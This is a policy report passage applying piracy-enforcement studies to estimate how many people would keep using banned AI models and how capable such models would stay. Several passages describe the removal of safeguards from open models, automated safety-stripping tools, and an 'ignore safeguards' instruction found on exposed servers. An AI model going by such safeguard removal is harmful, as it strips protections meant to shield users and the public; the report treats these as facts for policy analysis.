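A ban would make prohibited models harder and riskier to use, which would deter some people. The history of online piracy gives a rough idea of how many. Film and music companies have spent more than twenty years trying to make piracy harder or riskier, and economists have measured the effects of several of these attempts. Piracy usually fell at first. In Sweden and Germany, where researchers tracked the effects for at least six months, much of the decline had reversed by the end of the study period.

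### A rule for who takes part

A simple rule helps to compare these attempts. A person takes part if:

B > E + p × L

B is what the illegal copy is worth to that person in a year, beyond the best lawful alternative. E is the total value of the time, money and trouble involved. As in the formula for drug dealers' prices, p is the yearly chance of punishment and L is the payment that would make up for being punished. Here p is the person's own estimate of that chance, which may be far from the true one.

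Suppose 1,000 people would gain something from a prohibited model, with benefits spread evenly between $0 and $200 a year. If the effort costs each of them $20 and nobody risks punishment, 900 take part. Raising the effort to $60 leaves 700. If the effort stays at $20, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5,000 penalty adds 50 cents to each person's expected cost and deters two or three people. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a prison sentence that people would pay $100,000 to avoid adds $100 and leaves 400. A free lawful model that provides $100 of the same benefit also leaves 400, without any enforcement.

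| Measure | Where and when | Term it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against file sharers | United States, from 2003 | p |
| Law that let rights holders identify file sharers | Sweden, 2009 | p |
| Closing a site that linked to films | Germany, 2011; Brazil, 2015 | E |
| Closing a site that stored films | Megaupload, 2012 | E |
| Blocking sites | Britain, 2012–2014 | E |
| Cheap lawful streaming | Many countries | B |

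The rule leaves out principle. Some people obey a law because it is the law, and others share files because they object to it.

### Suing and identifying file sharers

The Recording Industry Association of America began suing individual file sharers in September 2003. The share of online Americans who downloaded music then fell by half, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004). The Media Leader's *Legal crackdown scares off music downloaders* reports a fall from 35 million people (29 per cent of American internet users) between March and May to 18 million (14 per cent) in November and December. A fifth of those who still downloaded music said the lawsuits had made them do so less often. People who had just read about the lawsuits had a reason to deny downloading music, so the true fall was probably smaller.

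Downloaders' risk of being sued was tiny. The first round of lawsuits named 261 people, about one in 134,000 of the spring's 35 million downloaders. With a typical settlement of around $3,000, the expected cost to each was about two cents. The RIAA went on to sue some 35,000 people in five years, which would have raised the expected cost to about 60 cents a year for each of those 35 million. Downloaders who stopped must have greatly overestimated the danger or reacted to something else, such as learning that the practice was illegal. The industry was counting on a wide reaction, and Bachmann (2007) notes in *Lesson Spurned* that its main goal was not to dissuade the individuals it sued.

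*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked the online sharing of more than 2,000 people, which avoided the problem of dishonest answers. Sharing fell after the legal threats, and people who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few. Plenty of music was still available on the networks afterwards, so the threats affected participation much more than supply.

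Downloading soon began to rise again. In a Pew survey published in April 2004, 14 per cent of online Americans said they had stopped downloading music, but the total number of downloaders was growing. Some of them were using legal services, and others had moved to lesser-known file-sharing programs.

Sweden tried to raise the risk for all file sharers at once with a law that let rights holders request the personal details of suspects (TorrentFreak, *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic*, 2014). The law took effect on 1 April 2009, and that day traffic through the country's internet exchanges peaked at about 110 gigabits per second instead of the usual 160 (CircleID, *Sweden's Internet Traffic Drops by a Third*). Traffic had been unusually high in the days before, so some people may have stocked up and then had less to download.

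In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland to estimate what would have happened without the law. They found that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 per cent and increased music sales by 36 per cent in the first six months. The traffic figure understates the fall in piracy because it includes everything else people do online. If file sharing made up half of all traffic, for example, file sharing would have had to fall by about a third to produce that reduction.

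Both effects then disappeared almost completely. Adermon and Liang thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. People seem to have expected prosecutions, seen very few, and lowered their estimate of p. A possession ban on AI models could lose its effect in the same way if the police rarely enforced it.

### Closing one large site

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, an online storage service where anyone with the link to a file could download it. American authorities shut it down on 19 January 2012, when it reportedly held 25 million gigabytes of users' files and accounted for 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. The share of internet users who visited Megaupload or its sister site ranged from under 2 per cent in the United States to nearly 17 per cent in Spain, and sales and rentals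 rose most where the sites had been most popular. The closure raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

Only a small share of Megaupload's users can have become customers. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure produced between 53,500 and 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in these countries in the month before, so there was one extra purchase or rental a week for every 360 to 450 visitors. The data cover only three studios' digital films, and other companies presumably gained too. But sales figures can't show how many of the remaining visitors gave up and how many found another pirate site.

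The German site kino.to listed links to films on cyberlockers and stored hardly any itself. It had 79 per cent of the visits to unlicensed streaming sites in Germany when the police seized it on 8 June 2011. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed the web browsing of 5,000 people in Germany throughout that year, and of 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain for comparison.

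The closure of kino.to cut visits to pirate sites by 27 per cent among people who had used it, and by 4.5 per cent among Germans as a whole. The fall was steepest in the first five weeks. Visits then picked up, because the films were still on the cyberlockers and other sites could link to them. Six months later, two rival sites and a group of 17 smaller ones each had about a third of the market. The researchers found no general increase in legal viewing. Six members of kino.to's management went to prison, for up to four and a half years, but new operators still entered the market.

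Press coverage seems to have increased piracy. Aguiar and colleagues found that Germans who had never visited kino.to but read news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent. The rise came mainly from readers of articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 people, who may have been more curious about piracy to begin with. An announced ban on AI models would attract far more coverage, much of which would have to name the models.

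A third closure falls between these two. In November 2015 Brazilian police raided MegafilmesHD, a site that linked to films in Portuguese and received about 60 million visits a month. *From Bootleg to Binge*, a working paper by Danaher, Hersh and Smith (July 2025), analysed the browsing of 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and three months after the raid. The site's users visited similar pirate sites 20 per cent more often than they otherwise would have, and Netflix 6 per cent more often. Men, city dwellers and people in professional jobs were the most likely to move to another pirate site. Students and the unemployed were the least likely to take up Netflix, probably because of the price.

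Danaher and Smith's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives funding from the Motion Picture Association of America, whose members want strong enforcement. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the centre's agreements guarantee his right to publish whatever he finds. The team has also published results that its funders would not welcome, including the next study's finding about The Pirate Bay.

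### Blocking one site or fifty-three

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The sites stayed online, and customers could still reach them through a VPN or find the same films elsewhere. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, before and for three months after each order.

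| Sites blocked | Other pirate sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | More visits to torrent sites | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Fewer visits to cyberlockers, no fall for torrent sites | More visits | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fewer visits | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

The Pirate Bay was the most popular pirate site in Britain, but its users already knew of others. With dozens of sites gone, a user was more likely to have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it worked and risk malware, which for some people was more trouble than paying.

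The 2014 order had a modest effect on visits to paid streaming sites. Affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month after the order, so an increase of 7 to 12 per cent is about one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues do not estimate the fall in piracy, because heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already declining slightly before the order. They also can't say whether people went back to their old habits after three months.

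In the 2013 results, people made fewer visits to cyberlockers after the order, but not to torrent sites. If the order had frightened them, they should have avoided every kind of pirate site. Many of the blocked sites had indexed files on cyberlockers, so the simplest explanation is that people could no longer find those files. This is evidence that the order reduced visits by increasing effort (E in the participation rule) rather than fear (p × L).

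A government that wanted to reduce casual use of prohibited models would therefore need to act against most well-known hubs and indexes at about the same time. Acting against them one by one gives users time to find others. Shadow libraries have survived for years partly because courts have usually dealt with them individually.

### Companies and unlicensed software

Companies that use software without paying for it face different risks because they have assets worth suing for, keep records, and have employees who may report them. The BSA, a trade group for software companies, invites people to report unlicensed software at work and has offered rewards of up to $1 million in the United States. After a report, it typically asks the company to audit its own computers and pay a settlement.

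A company's risk of exposure rises steeply with the number of people who know about the offence. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 5 per cent with five people, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. A hobbyist who runs a model alone at home has no colleagues who could report it.

In 2000, a BSA raid on Ernie Ball, a Californian guitar-string maker, found a few dozen unlicensed copies of programs. The firm paid $65,000 to settle and $35,000 in legal fees, according to a 2003 interview by David Becker of CNET. Its owner, Sterling Ball, was so angry at the publicity that he had Microsoft's products removed, and the firm moved to open-source software. It was able to stop breaking the law without becoming a paying customer because it had a free, legal alternative.

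The best-known figures on software piracy come from the BSA. Its 2018 *Global Software Survey* estimated that 37 per cent of the software on the world's personal computers was unlicensed in 2017, down from 43 per cent in 2013. The rate was 15 per cent in the United States and 66 per cent in China. These figures combine home and office computers, so they do not measure business piracy alone. The BSA derived them by subtracting an estimate of licensed copies from an estimate of all installed copies, and it has an interest in a high total.

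The Chinese rate was about 90 per cent in 2004 and fell a long way over the next 13 years. Audits may have contributed, but China's government also told computer makers in 2006 to install licensed operating systems before sale, and many software companies moved to online subscriptions, which are harder to copy. The BSA's figures can't separate these causes, but they suggest that unlicensed use can remain common for decades in a country where companies see little risk.

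Audits should work better against prohibited AI models than they did against unlicensed software. A company with too few software licences can often settle by buying more, but no payment would make a prohibited model lawful. Customers, insurers and investors could also demand a written assurance that a business doesn't use one. Small firms in countries with weak enforcement would probably keep using prohibited models, as they did with unlicensed software.

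### Release groups and police raids

Most pirated films and programs used to come from a few hundred organised groups, known collectively as the Scene. Their suppliers obtained a film or program before its release, often through a job at a disc factory, a cinema or a reviewer's office. Crackers removed the copy protection, and couriers moved the result between private servers. The groups competed to be first and mostly worked for prestige. Their files then leaked to public sites, usually against the groups' own rules.

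Police have raided these groups several times:

- Operation Buccaneer, in December 2001, broke up DrinkOrDie, a group that specialised in software. Hew Griffiths, one of its leaders, was living in Australia. He was extradited to the United States and received a 51-month sentence in 2007.
- Operation Fastlink, in April 2004, involved more than 120 searches in the United States and ten other countries.
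- Operation Site Down, in June 2005, involved about 90 searches in 11 countries.
- In August 2020 police in many countries seized servers linked to the Sparks Group, which obtained film discs before their release date. American prosecutors charged three people.

DrinkOrDie did not return, but other groups released the same kinds of files. The 2020 raids had the sharpest visible effect. In public databases of new Scene releases, daily output fell from nearly 2,000 to fewer than 200 within about a week. Charges against three people can't directly explain so large a fall, so most of it must have come from groups that went quiet or lost access to shared servers. Releases picked up again once the groups judged it safe.

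A group can be replaced if other people have its skills and sources. Scene groups were replaceable because hundreds of people could crack a program and many people handled every new film. The people who quantize prohibited models or remove their safeguards would also be replaceable, since automated tools now do much of that work. Suppliers of new large models would be far harder to replace, because only a few organisations can train one. Raids on volunteers could slow the flow of variants for weeks or months, while preventing a single leak might keep a whole generation of models out of the networks.

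### Lawful alternatives and piracy today

Enforcement is only one reason people stop pirating. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) argues that markets, not enforcement, drive down copyright infringement. In the participation rule, a cheap service such as Spotify or Netflix reduces B, because a pirated copy offers little that a subscriber doesn't already have. The service has this effect on everybody, every month, whereas the fear of a lawsuit fades.

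The argument fits the enforcement studies fairly well. Germans had no popular subscription service for films in 2011, and the closure of kino.to did not increase lawful viewing. British viewers had Netflix by 2014, and some of those affected by the blocks turned to it. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper lawful services might have changed the German result. But the countries and measures also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the lawful services mattered.

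Piracy has also grown again. MUSO, a British company that tracks visits to pirate sites and sells anti-piracy services, found that visits worldwide rose from about 130 billion in 2020 to 229 billion in 2023, then fell to 216 billion in 2024. A common explanation is that the lawful option has become worse because films and series are now spread over many subscriptions with rising prices. The totals count visits, not people, and include a great deal of pirated manga, which readers may open one chapter at a time. Even so, the audience for piracy remains enormous after two decades of enforcement.

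### Which effects would carry over to AI models

A ban's effect on use varies most with the lawful alternatives that remain. If a government banned a few models and left comparable ones on sale, B would be small for most people. Ordinary use of the prohibited models should then fall further than piracy did, even with little enforcement. The main exception would be people who wanted something that lawful models refuse to do.

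In the British and Brazilian studies, some pirates switched to a lawful service that offered much the same thing. A ban on every AI model above a certain ability would remove that option. Users would have to choose between a prohibited model, a much weaker lawful one and doing the work themselves. B would be large for anyone whose job had come to depend on AI, so the same amount of enforcement should deter a smaller share of them.

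Punishment could deter users of prohibited models more than it deterred pirates. Ordinary downloaders of music and films rarely risked more than a civil settlement, while a possession offence like Britain's can carry a prison sentence. The RIAA sued an average of about one downloader in 5,000 a year. At those odds, a $3,000 settlement adds 60 cents to the expected annual cost, while a prison sentence that people would pay $100,000 to avoid adds $20. But prosecutors may be reluctant to seek prison for someone who merely kept an old model, and a severe penalty that nobody receives would probably lose its effect, as the Swedish law did.

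Closing and blocking sites should affect people who already have a model less than it affects film pirates. Someone who pirates films wants a new one every few days, so every closure gets in the way. One download of a model is enough for years of local inference. Closures would therefore mostly affect newcomers, people who wanted an update and customers of hosted services. Customers of a hosted service, like users of a pirate streaming site, all lose access on the day it closes.

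It is unclear how long the effects would last. File sharers in Sweden had a reason to come back because musicians kept releasing songs. After a national ban, foreign developers would also keep releasing models, and people who had deleted an old one might return for a better one. Under a treaty that stopped new releases, people who deleted a model out of fear would have less reason to return, so even a short period of strict enforcement might permanently reduce the number of users. This cannot be tested against past piracy cases, because the supply of new music and films never stopped.

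## Who would join, and how many

People who kept using prohibited models after a ban would range from casual hobbyists to professional criminals, and most would only run files that others supplied. Nobody has reliably counted how many people run models on their own machines today or knows what share would continue illegally. A rough calculation gives a middle estimate of about 210,000 users under a ban in one large country and 2.1 million under a broad treaty that punishes only suppliers, but either figure could be several times too high or too low.

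### Hobbyists and people who want privacy

Many people run models at home because it costs nothing per message and keeps their conversations off a company's servers. It takes little skill. Windows Central's *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI* describes getting a model working in about five minutes, though on a new laptop with an unusually powerful graphics chip. The app that ran the model also found and downloaded it. After a ban, a lawful app would stop listing prohibited models, so a newcomer would have to find a file elsewhere and judge whether it was genuine.

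Hardware limits hobbyists more than skill does. According to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*, an everyday computer with 16 GB of memory can run a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters takes 43 GB. Nvidia's $3,999 desktop for AI developers ran one at 4.42 tokens per second, slightly slower than most people read. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, needs about 600 GB. Most hobbyists would therefore keep using small models, and people with gaming computers would have the widest choice.

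Casual hobbyists would probably stop soon after a ban, because they would lose little. People who care about privacy would have a stronger reason to continue if every lawful alternative sent their text to a company. If the law still allowed some small models, most of this group could switch to one and keep their privacy.

### People who want what lawful models refuse

People who want sexual text or images often can't get them from mainstream services. Cloud companies rarely offer uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 available in October 2025 on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to many providers. Users therefore run such models themselves or use small specialised websites and Telegram bots, which need only a phone.

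Users' response to a ban would depend on what they wanted from the model. An adult who wants legal erotic fiction would probably move to a lawful service that offered it. Someone producing child abuse images already risks prison, so making it a crime to possess the model would add less to their risk than to that of an otherwise law-abiding user.

Criminals would also be hard to deter, because a fraudster who already risks five years in prison has little reason to fear a smaller penalty for using a prohibited model. Their skills vary widely, and professional gangs can afford hardware that hobbyists can't. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications that used uncensored models, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This overstates the criminal share, because the category includes hacking and fraud but also content that merely exploits the lack of safeguards. The figure also counts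 published programs rather than people, and many of those programs may have no users. The studies of cybercrime forums found that most criminals use whichever model works best, which is usually a lawful one.

### Small firms and freelancers

Businesses suddenly lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful closed models, in June 2026. The American government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using them, and Anthropic took both offline because screening users was too complicated. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted the founder of a music start-up who said that losing Fable had made him realise "it's almost like a drug". He came to see open models as an alternative.

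Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90 per cent that month, according to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. The withdrawal can't explain the whole rise, because a strong and cheap Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out at about the same time. Still, the episode suggests that many businesses will change models quickly if the replacement is lawful and easy to get.

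An illegal replacement is much less attractive to a firm with staff and customers who might report it. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of those using open models, 51 per cent ran them in finished products or working systems. Among professional developers, the figure was between 53 and 57 per cent at firms of every size, so small firms depend on open models about as often as large ones do. The developers had most difficulty with deployment, scaling and maintenance. A ban would make all three harder, because suppliers could no longer openly offer updates or support.

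Freelancers could hide their use more easily. A translator or programmer who works at home has no colleagues, and clients usually can't tell from the finished work which model helped produce it. If lawful models became much worse or more expensive, freelancers would probably be the business users most likely to keep using prohibited ones.

### Researchers, archivists and objectors

Researchers would want prohibited models to study them or repeat earlier experiments. They have the skill, and some have access to university machines that can run the largest models. But universities keep records, and publishing results from a prohibited model would reveal that the researcher had used it. Most researchers would stop using them, or apply for permission if the law allowed it, as Britain's section 72 does for authorised testing.

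Archivists need disks and patience more than skill or powerful chips. Some would give up after the first prosecution, while others would keep going because of the threat of deletion. Archivists would be a tiny share of the people who joined, however much they mattered to a model's survival.

Political objectors would share models, even ones they never ran, because they opposed the ban. Some might do so openly and welcome a trial for the publicity. Sweden's Pirate Party campaigned against stricter copyright enforcement and won about 7 per cent of the Swedish vote in the European election of June 2009, two months after the country's law on identifying file sharers took effect. Objectors to an AI ban might likewise affect how strictly governments enforced it more than how many copies circulated.

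### States that shelter or supply the rest

A state that stays outside a treaty could allow a hub to operate openly on its territory. It would only need to ignore complaints from abroad, as some countries do with pirate sites. For everyone else, the treaty would then work much like a national ban.

Many countries could shelter a hub, but few have developers able to train a leading model. A government with such developers could release new models to earn money, gain influence or weaken a rival. Threatening individual users with prison would not deter it, so other governments would have to use sanctions, chip controls or bargaining.

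States would add few people to the total, but they could greatly affect how easily everyone else obtains models. The estimates below for a broad treaty assume that no important state openly shelters a hub.

### How few people contribute

Most people who joined would only run models. A smaller number would host copies or seed them, and fewer still would repackage or fine-tune them. The classic evidence for this pattern comes from Gnutella, an early file-sharing network without a central server. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) analysed 24 hours of its traffic and found that almost 70 per cent of users shared no files. The top 1 per cent of sharing computers returned nearly half of all search responses.

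"Free Riding on Gnutella" covered 33,335 computers on the file-sharing network on a weekend in August 2000. The top 1 per cent offered 37 per cent of the files, and the top 20 per cent offered 98 per cent. Sharing files didn't mean anyone wanted them, since about 63 per cent of the computers that shared something never answered a search. Only about one computer in eight shared files and answered at least one search.

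Adar and Huberman could not see who downloaded what, so some of those they called free riders may have neither shared nor downloaded anything. Their sample also included people who had joined only briefly. But free riding persisted, and *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) concluded that it was doing increasing damage to the network's performance.

BitTorrent users would contribute more than Gnutella users did, because the software uploads pieces of a file while downloading it. Repackaging or fine-tuning a model still takes deliberate effort. 10a Labs' figures imply that about 1,800 accounts altered or repackaged uncensored models over 26 months, allowing for accounts that did both. Hugging Face has 13 million registered users, or about 7,000 for each of these accounts.

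A few contributors can supply many people. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, as individuals and small groups quantized and adapted models made by large companies.

The work has also become easier. 10a Labs had identified about 640 producers when a tool automated the removal of safeguards, and more than 1,055 four and a half months later. About 49 per cent of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning. A lack of skill would therefore do little to limit the number of contributors after a ban, while unwillingness to publish illegal files would limit it much more.

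Adar and Huberman warned Gnutella's users that their large numbers protected them less than they thought, because the music industry could sue the few people who supplied most of the files. Police could likewise target the main suppliers of prohibited models, though this would barely affect people who already had a working model.

### Counting the people who run models today

Ollama (2026) reported the largest direct count of people running AI models locally in the July 2026 press release announcing its latest funding. It said that 8.9 million developers used its software each month, twice as many as in January, but the company has an interest in reporting a high number.

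Some of these people don't run models locally. Ollama also rents out its own computers for models too big for a home machine, as The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* explains, and neither account separates local use from rented use. The company also doesn't explain how it identifies a developer, so it might count someone with a laptop and a server twice.

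Ollama also reports almost a million new installations a week. At that rate, it would gain about 25 million in half a year, but its monthly users rose by only about 4.5 million. Although the weekly rate may have been lower in early 2026, the gap suggests that many people try the program and leave, or that many installations are on automated servers. The 8.9 million leaves out everyone who uses only other programs, such as LM Studio, and most people who run image models at home.

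Internet scans give an independent but much lower count. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a firm that maps computers on the internet, to look for publicly accessible Ollama servers. *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS published in January 2026, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30 per cent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

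By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed everyone who kept that setting. The 175,108 exposed servers equal about 2 per cent of Ollama's reported users. The scan may have counted some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change. SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of the servers only once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations.

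The scan is more useful for showing what people run. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, appearing on 26 per cent of servers, and smaller ones were close behind. Of all the model versions SentinelLABS observed, 72 per cent used 4-bit formats. The researchers found a standard instruction to ignore safeguards on only 201 servers, but this is a minimum because they could not see every server's instructions.

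People without suitable hardware could also use a prohibited model through exposed servers. Many of these servers accept requests from strangers without a password, while the owner pays for the electricity. An owner might become a supplier by accident, and would have good reason to close the server once a ban made that an offence.

| Measure | Count | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
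|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama's monthly users, July 2026 | 8.9 million | Includes cloud users and perhaps people with several machines | Omits other programs |
| Exposed Ollama servers, over 293 days | 175,108 | Some home addresses change | Misses machines with default settings |
| Persistent exposed servers | About 23,000 | Includes company servers | Misses machines used occasionally |
| Hugging Face's registered users | 13 million | Includes people who never run a model | Omits people who download without an account |
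| Accounts altering or repackaging uncensored models | About 1,800 | One person may have several accounts | Omits other hubs and private sharing |

Surveys show how many users of open models already have a substitute, but not how many people would join an underground network. In SlashData's survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 29 per cent used nothing else, so about 37 per cent of open-model users relied on them alone. The share was much lower in *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners. Of its respondents, 45 per cent used open-weight models, and more than 90 per cent of those also used closed ones, so fewer than 10 per cent of open-weight users relied on open models alone.

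The two surveys reached different people. SlashData's sample was global, with especially high use of open models in East Asia. Both surveys cover developers, who are more likely than hobbyists to have an employer paying for a closed model, so the share of home users who rely only on open models could be higher than either figure.

### A formula for the number of users

The estimates below count people who have run a prohibited model in the past month, a year after the ban begins, either locally or through an underground host. They assume that the ban covers nearly all open-weight models, including small ones, and that closed models stay lawful. The calculation adds current local users who would continue to new entrants who lose lawful access:

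users = r × (L × a + H × t)

- L is the number of people who run open-weight models locally before the ban.
- a is the share of them who don't already use a closed model.
- H is the number of other people who lose lawful access to an open-weight model that a company ran for them.
- t is the share of those people who would turn to the underground if using it were legal.
- r is the share of both groups who would still take part given the penalties.

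| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 million | 9 million | 15 million |
| a | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| H | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| t | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

The middle value of L is Ollama's figure, rounded. The low value allows for cloud users and double counting, and the high value for other programs. The range for a comes from the two surveys and assumes that everyone who already uses a closed model would give up the prohibited one. Some would keep using both for privacy or to save money, so this makes the estimate too low.

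H is much less certain. Mozilla says that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use, while the Open Source Initiative, citing the same Mozilla report, puts their share at 20 per cent, measured in tokens. Both figures measure use rather than the number of users, and automated programs produce much of that use. If a billion people use AI and a tenth of them would lose an open model, H is 100 million. The billion and the tenth are guesses, and so is t, because no ban has yet forced people to choose between a closed model and an illegal open one.

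### Three kinds of ban

The first case is a ban in one large country with a fifth of the world's local users and a fifth of the people in H. Possession is an offence, but the police rarely enforce the ban, and foreign developers keep publishing models. I set r at 25 to 75 per cent. The upper end is close to what happened in Germany, where kino.to's users made 27 per cent fewer visits to pirate sites after it closed. The lower end is a guess. I set it lower because pirates had already decided to break the law, whereas most people who run models today have not.

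The second case is a broad treaty that punishes suppliers but lets people keep and run the models they have. Using a model is legal, so r is 100 per cent.

The third case is a broad treaty with possession offences that the police actively enforce. In this case, r ranges from 10 to 50 per cent. The upper end comes from the American lawsuits against file sharers, after which the number of people who said they downloaded music fell by about half. A real risk of prison should deter more people than those lawsuits did, so the range extends down to 10 per cent, though that figure is a guess.

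| Ban | r | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large country | 25%, 50%, 75% | 30,000 | 210,000 | 980,000 |
| Treaty, suppliers only | 100% | 600,000 | 2.1 million | 6.6 million |
| Treaty, enforced possession offences | 10%, 25%, 50% | 60,000 | 525,000 | 3.3 million |

These totals are this report's own calculations, not published figures. The low column uses the lowest value for every input and the high column uses the highest, so totals near the middle are more likely than either extreme.

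A treaty that punishes only suppliers would leave the largest number of users, but most would be privately running an old model file. Many would stop as closed models improved, even without pressure from the police.

The figure for one country is smaller mainly because it covers a fifth as many people. But as a share of those people, it is about twice as high as the figure under a treaty with enforced possession offences, because the middle estimate of r is 50 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

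### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time to show where better evidence would help most. It starts from the middle estimate of 525,000 for a treaty with enforced possession offences.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| r, willingness despite penalties | 210,000 | 1.05 million |
| a, no closed model already in use | 300,000 | 910,000 |
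| L, current local users | 325,000 | 825,000 |
| t, new entrants' interest | 475,000 | 700,000 |

The two most important inputs, r and a, multiply to give the share of current local users who would continue under a ban. The middle estimate is 5 per cent, but the share could be anywhere from 1 to about 18 per cent. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even with a perfect count of today's users. Surveying local users about what they would do under a ban would help more, although they may not know or may not admit it.

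The breadth of the ban could matter more than any of these inputs. SentinelLABS found mostly small models on exposed servers, so if the ban covered only models with at least 70 billion parameters, most current local users could probably keep running their models legally. The number of illegal users might then be a small fraction of the estimate.

A ban that also covered closed models would instead increase the number of users. Nobody would have a lawful substitute, so a would rise to 100 per cent, and H might rise to the full billion people who use AI. With the other inputs at their middle values, a treaty with enforced possession offences would leave about 3 million users, nearly six times as many. Even that assumes only 0.3 per cent of the billion would be interested, which seems low if people had come to depend on AI for their work.

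### Comparison with drug buyers and BitTorrent users

Darknet drug buyers are a useful comparison for the third case, because they also commit an offence, need some technical skill and risk being defrauded. Nobody has a good count of them. If darknet markets took in $2.6 billion in 2025, as one firm estimated, and the average buyer spent between $500 and $5,000 that year, the markets had between 520,000 and 5.2 million buyers. The middle estimate of 525,000 users of prohibited models is at the bottom of that range. This seems plausible, since drug buyers, unlike users of prohibited models, can't switch to a lawful subscription.

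BitTorrent had hundreds of millions of users in 2010, according to Cuevas and colleagues. Even the 2.1 million users under a suppliers-only treaty would equal about 1 per cent of 200 million BitTorrent users. Prohibited models should have a much smaller audience than films, so an estimate of 100 million users would need a special explanation, such as a ban that left people with no useful lawful AI.

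The estimate could be too low, judging by the Telegram bots that make fake nude images. The totals these bots displayed in 2024 were consistent with about a million monthly users, which is more than the middle estimate for every type of prohibited model when possession offences are enforced. Those users didn't need a computer that could run the models, and many had little reason to fear the police at the time. If underground hosts could offer prohibited models as conveniently, newcomers might outnumber the people who run models at home.

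In every case, there would be far fewer contributors than users. The 1,800 accounts in 10a Labs' data are about one for every 5,000 of Ollama's monthly users. At the same ratio, 525,000 users of prohibited models would include about 110 people who altered or repackaged them. The real number could be several times higher, because 10a Labs counted only uncensored models and committed contributors are less likely to quit than casual users. But police in several countries could investigate even a thousand people individually, which would be impossible with half a million users.

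## How capable the underground could become

When a ban began, the underground would already have models only a few months behind the best closed ones. Volunteers could improve a model's skills in one area and write better software to go with it, but training a new generation would take far more computing power than they could easily assemble. Unless a government sheltered developers, the best prohibited models would probably remain close in capability to those that existed when the ban started.

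### The models it would inherit

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score. The average gap was 8 points, but the uncertainty around one model's score can be wider.

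Other estimates are similar. The institute had put the lag at about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Hugging Face, which benefits when open models are popular, gives two to five months in its autumn 2026 report, though the only source for that figure here is a news aggregator, AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander puts the lag at about six months and expects it to stay there. The true lag may be longer, because tuning a model for well-known tests can raise its scores more than its usefulness.

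Stronger open-weight models have come out since Epoch's May analysis. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and TechInformed reports that its licence permits use, modification and distribution, with extra terms for some large businesses. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to Vanguard's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

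Cyberattacks are the sensitive area with the best public measurements. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on a set of simulated company networks.

On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On one of the simulated networks, which had about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack by AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models had caught up somewhat. The networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results are weak evidence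 of how a model would fare against a well-protected company.

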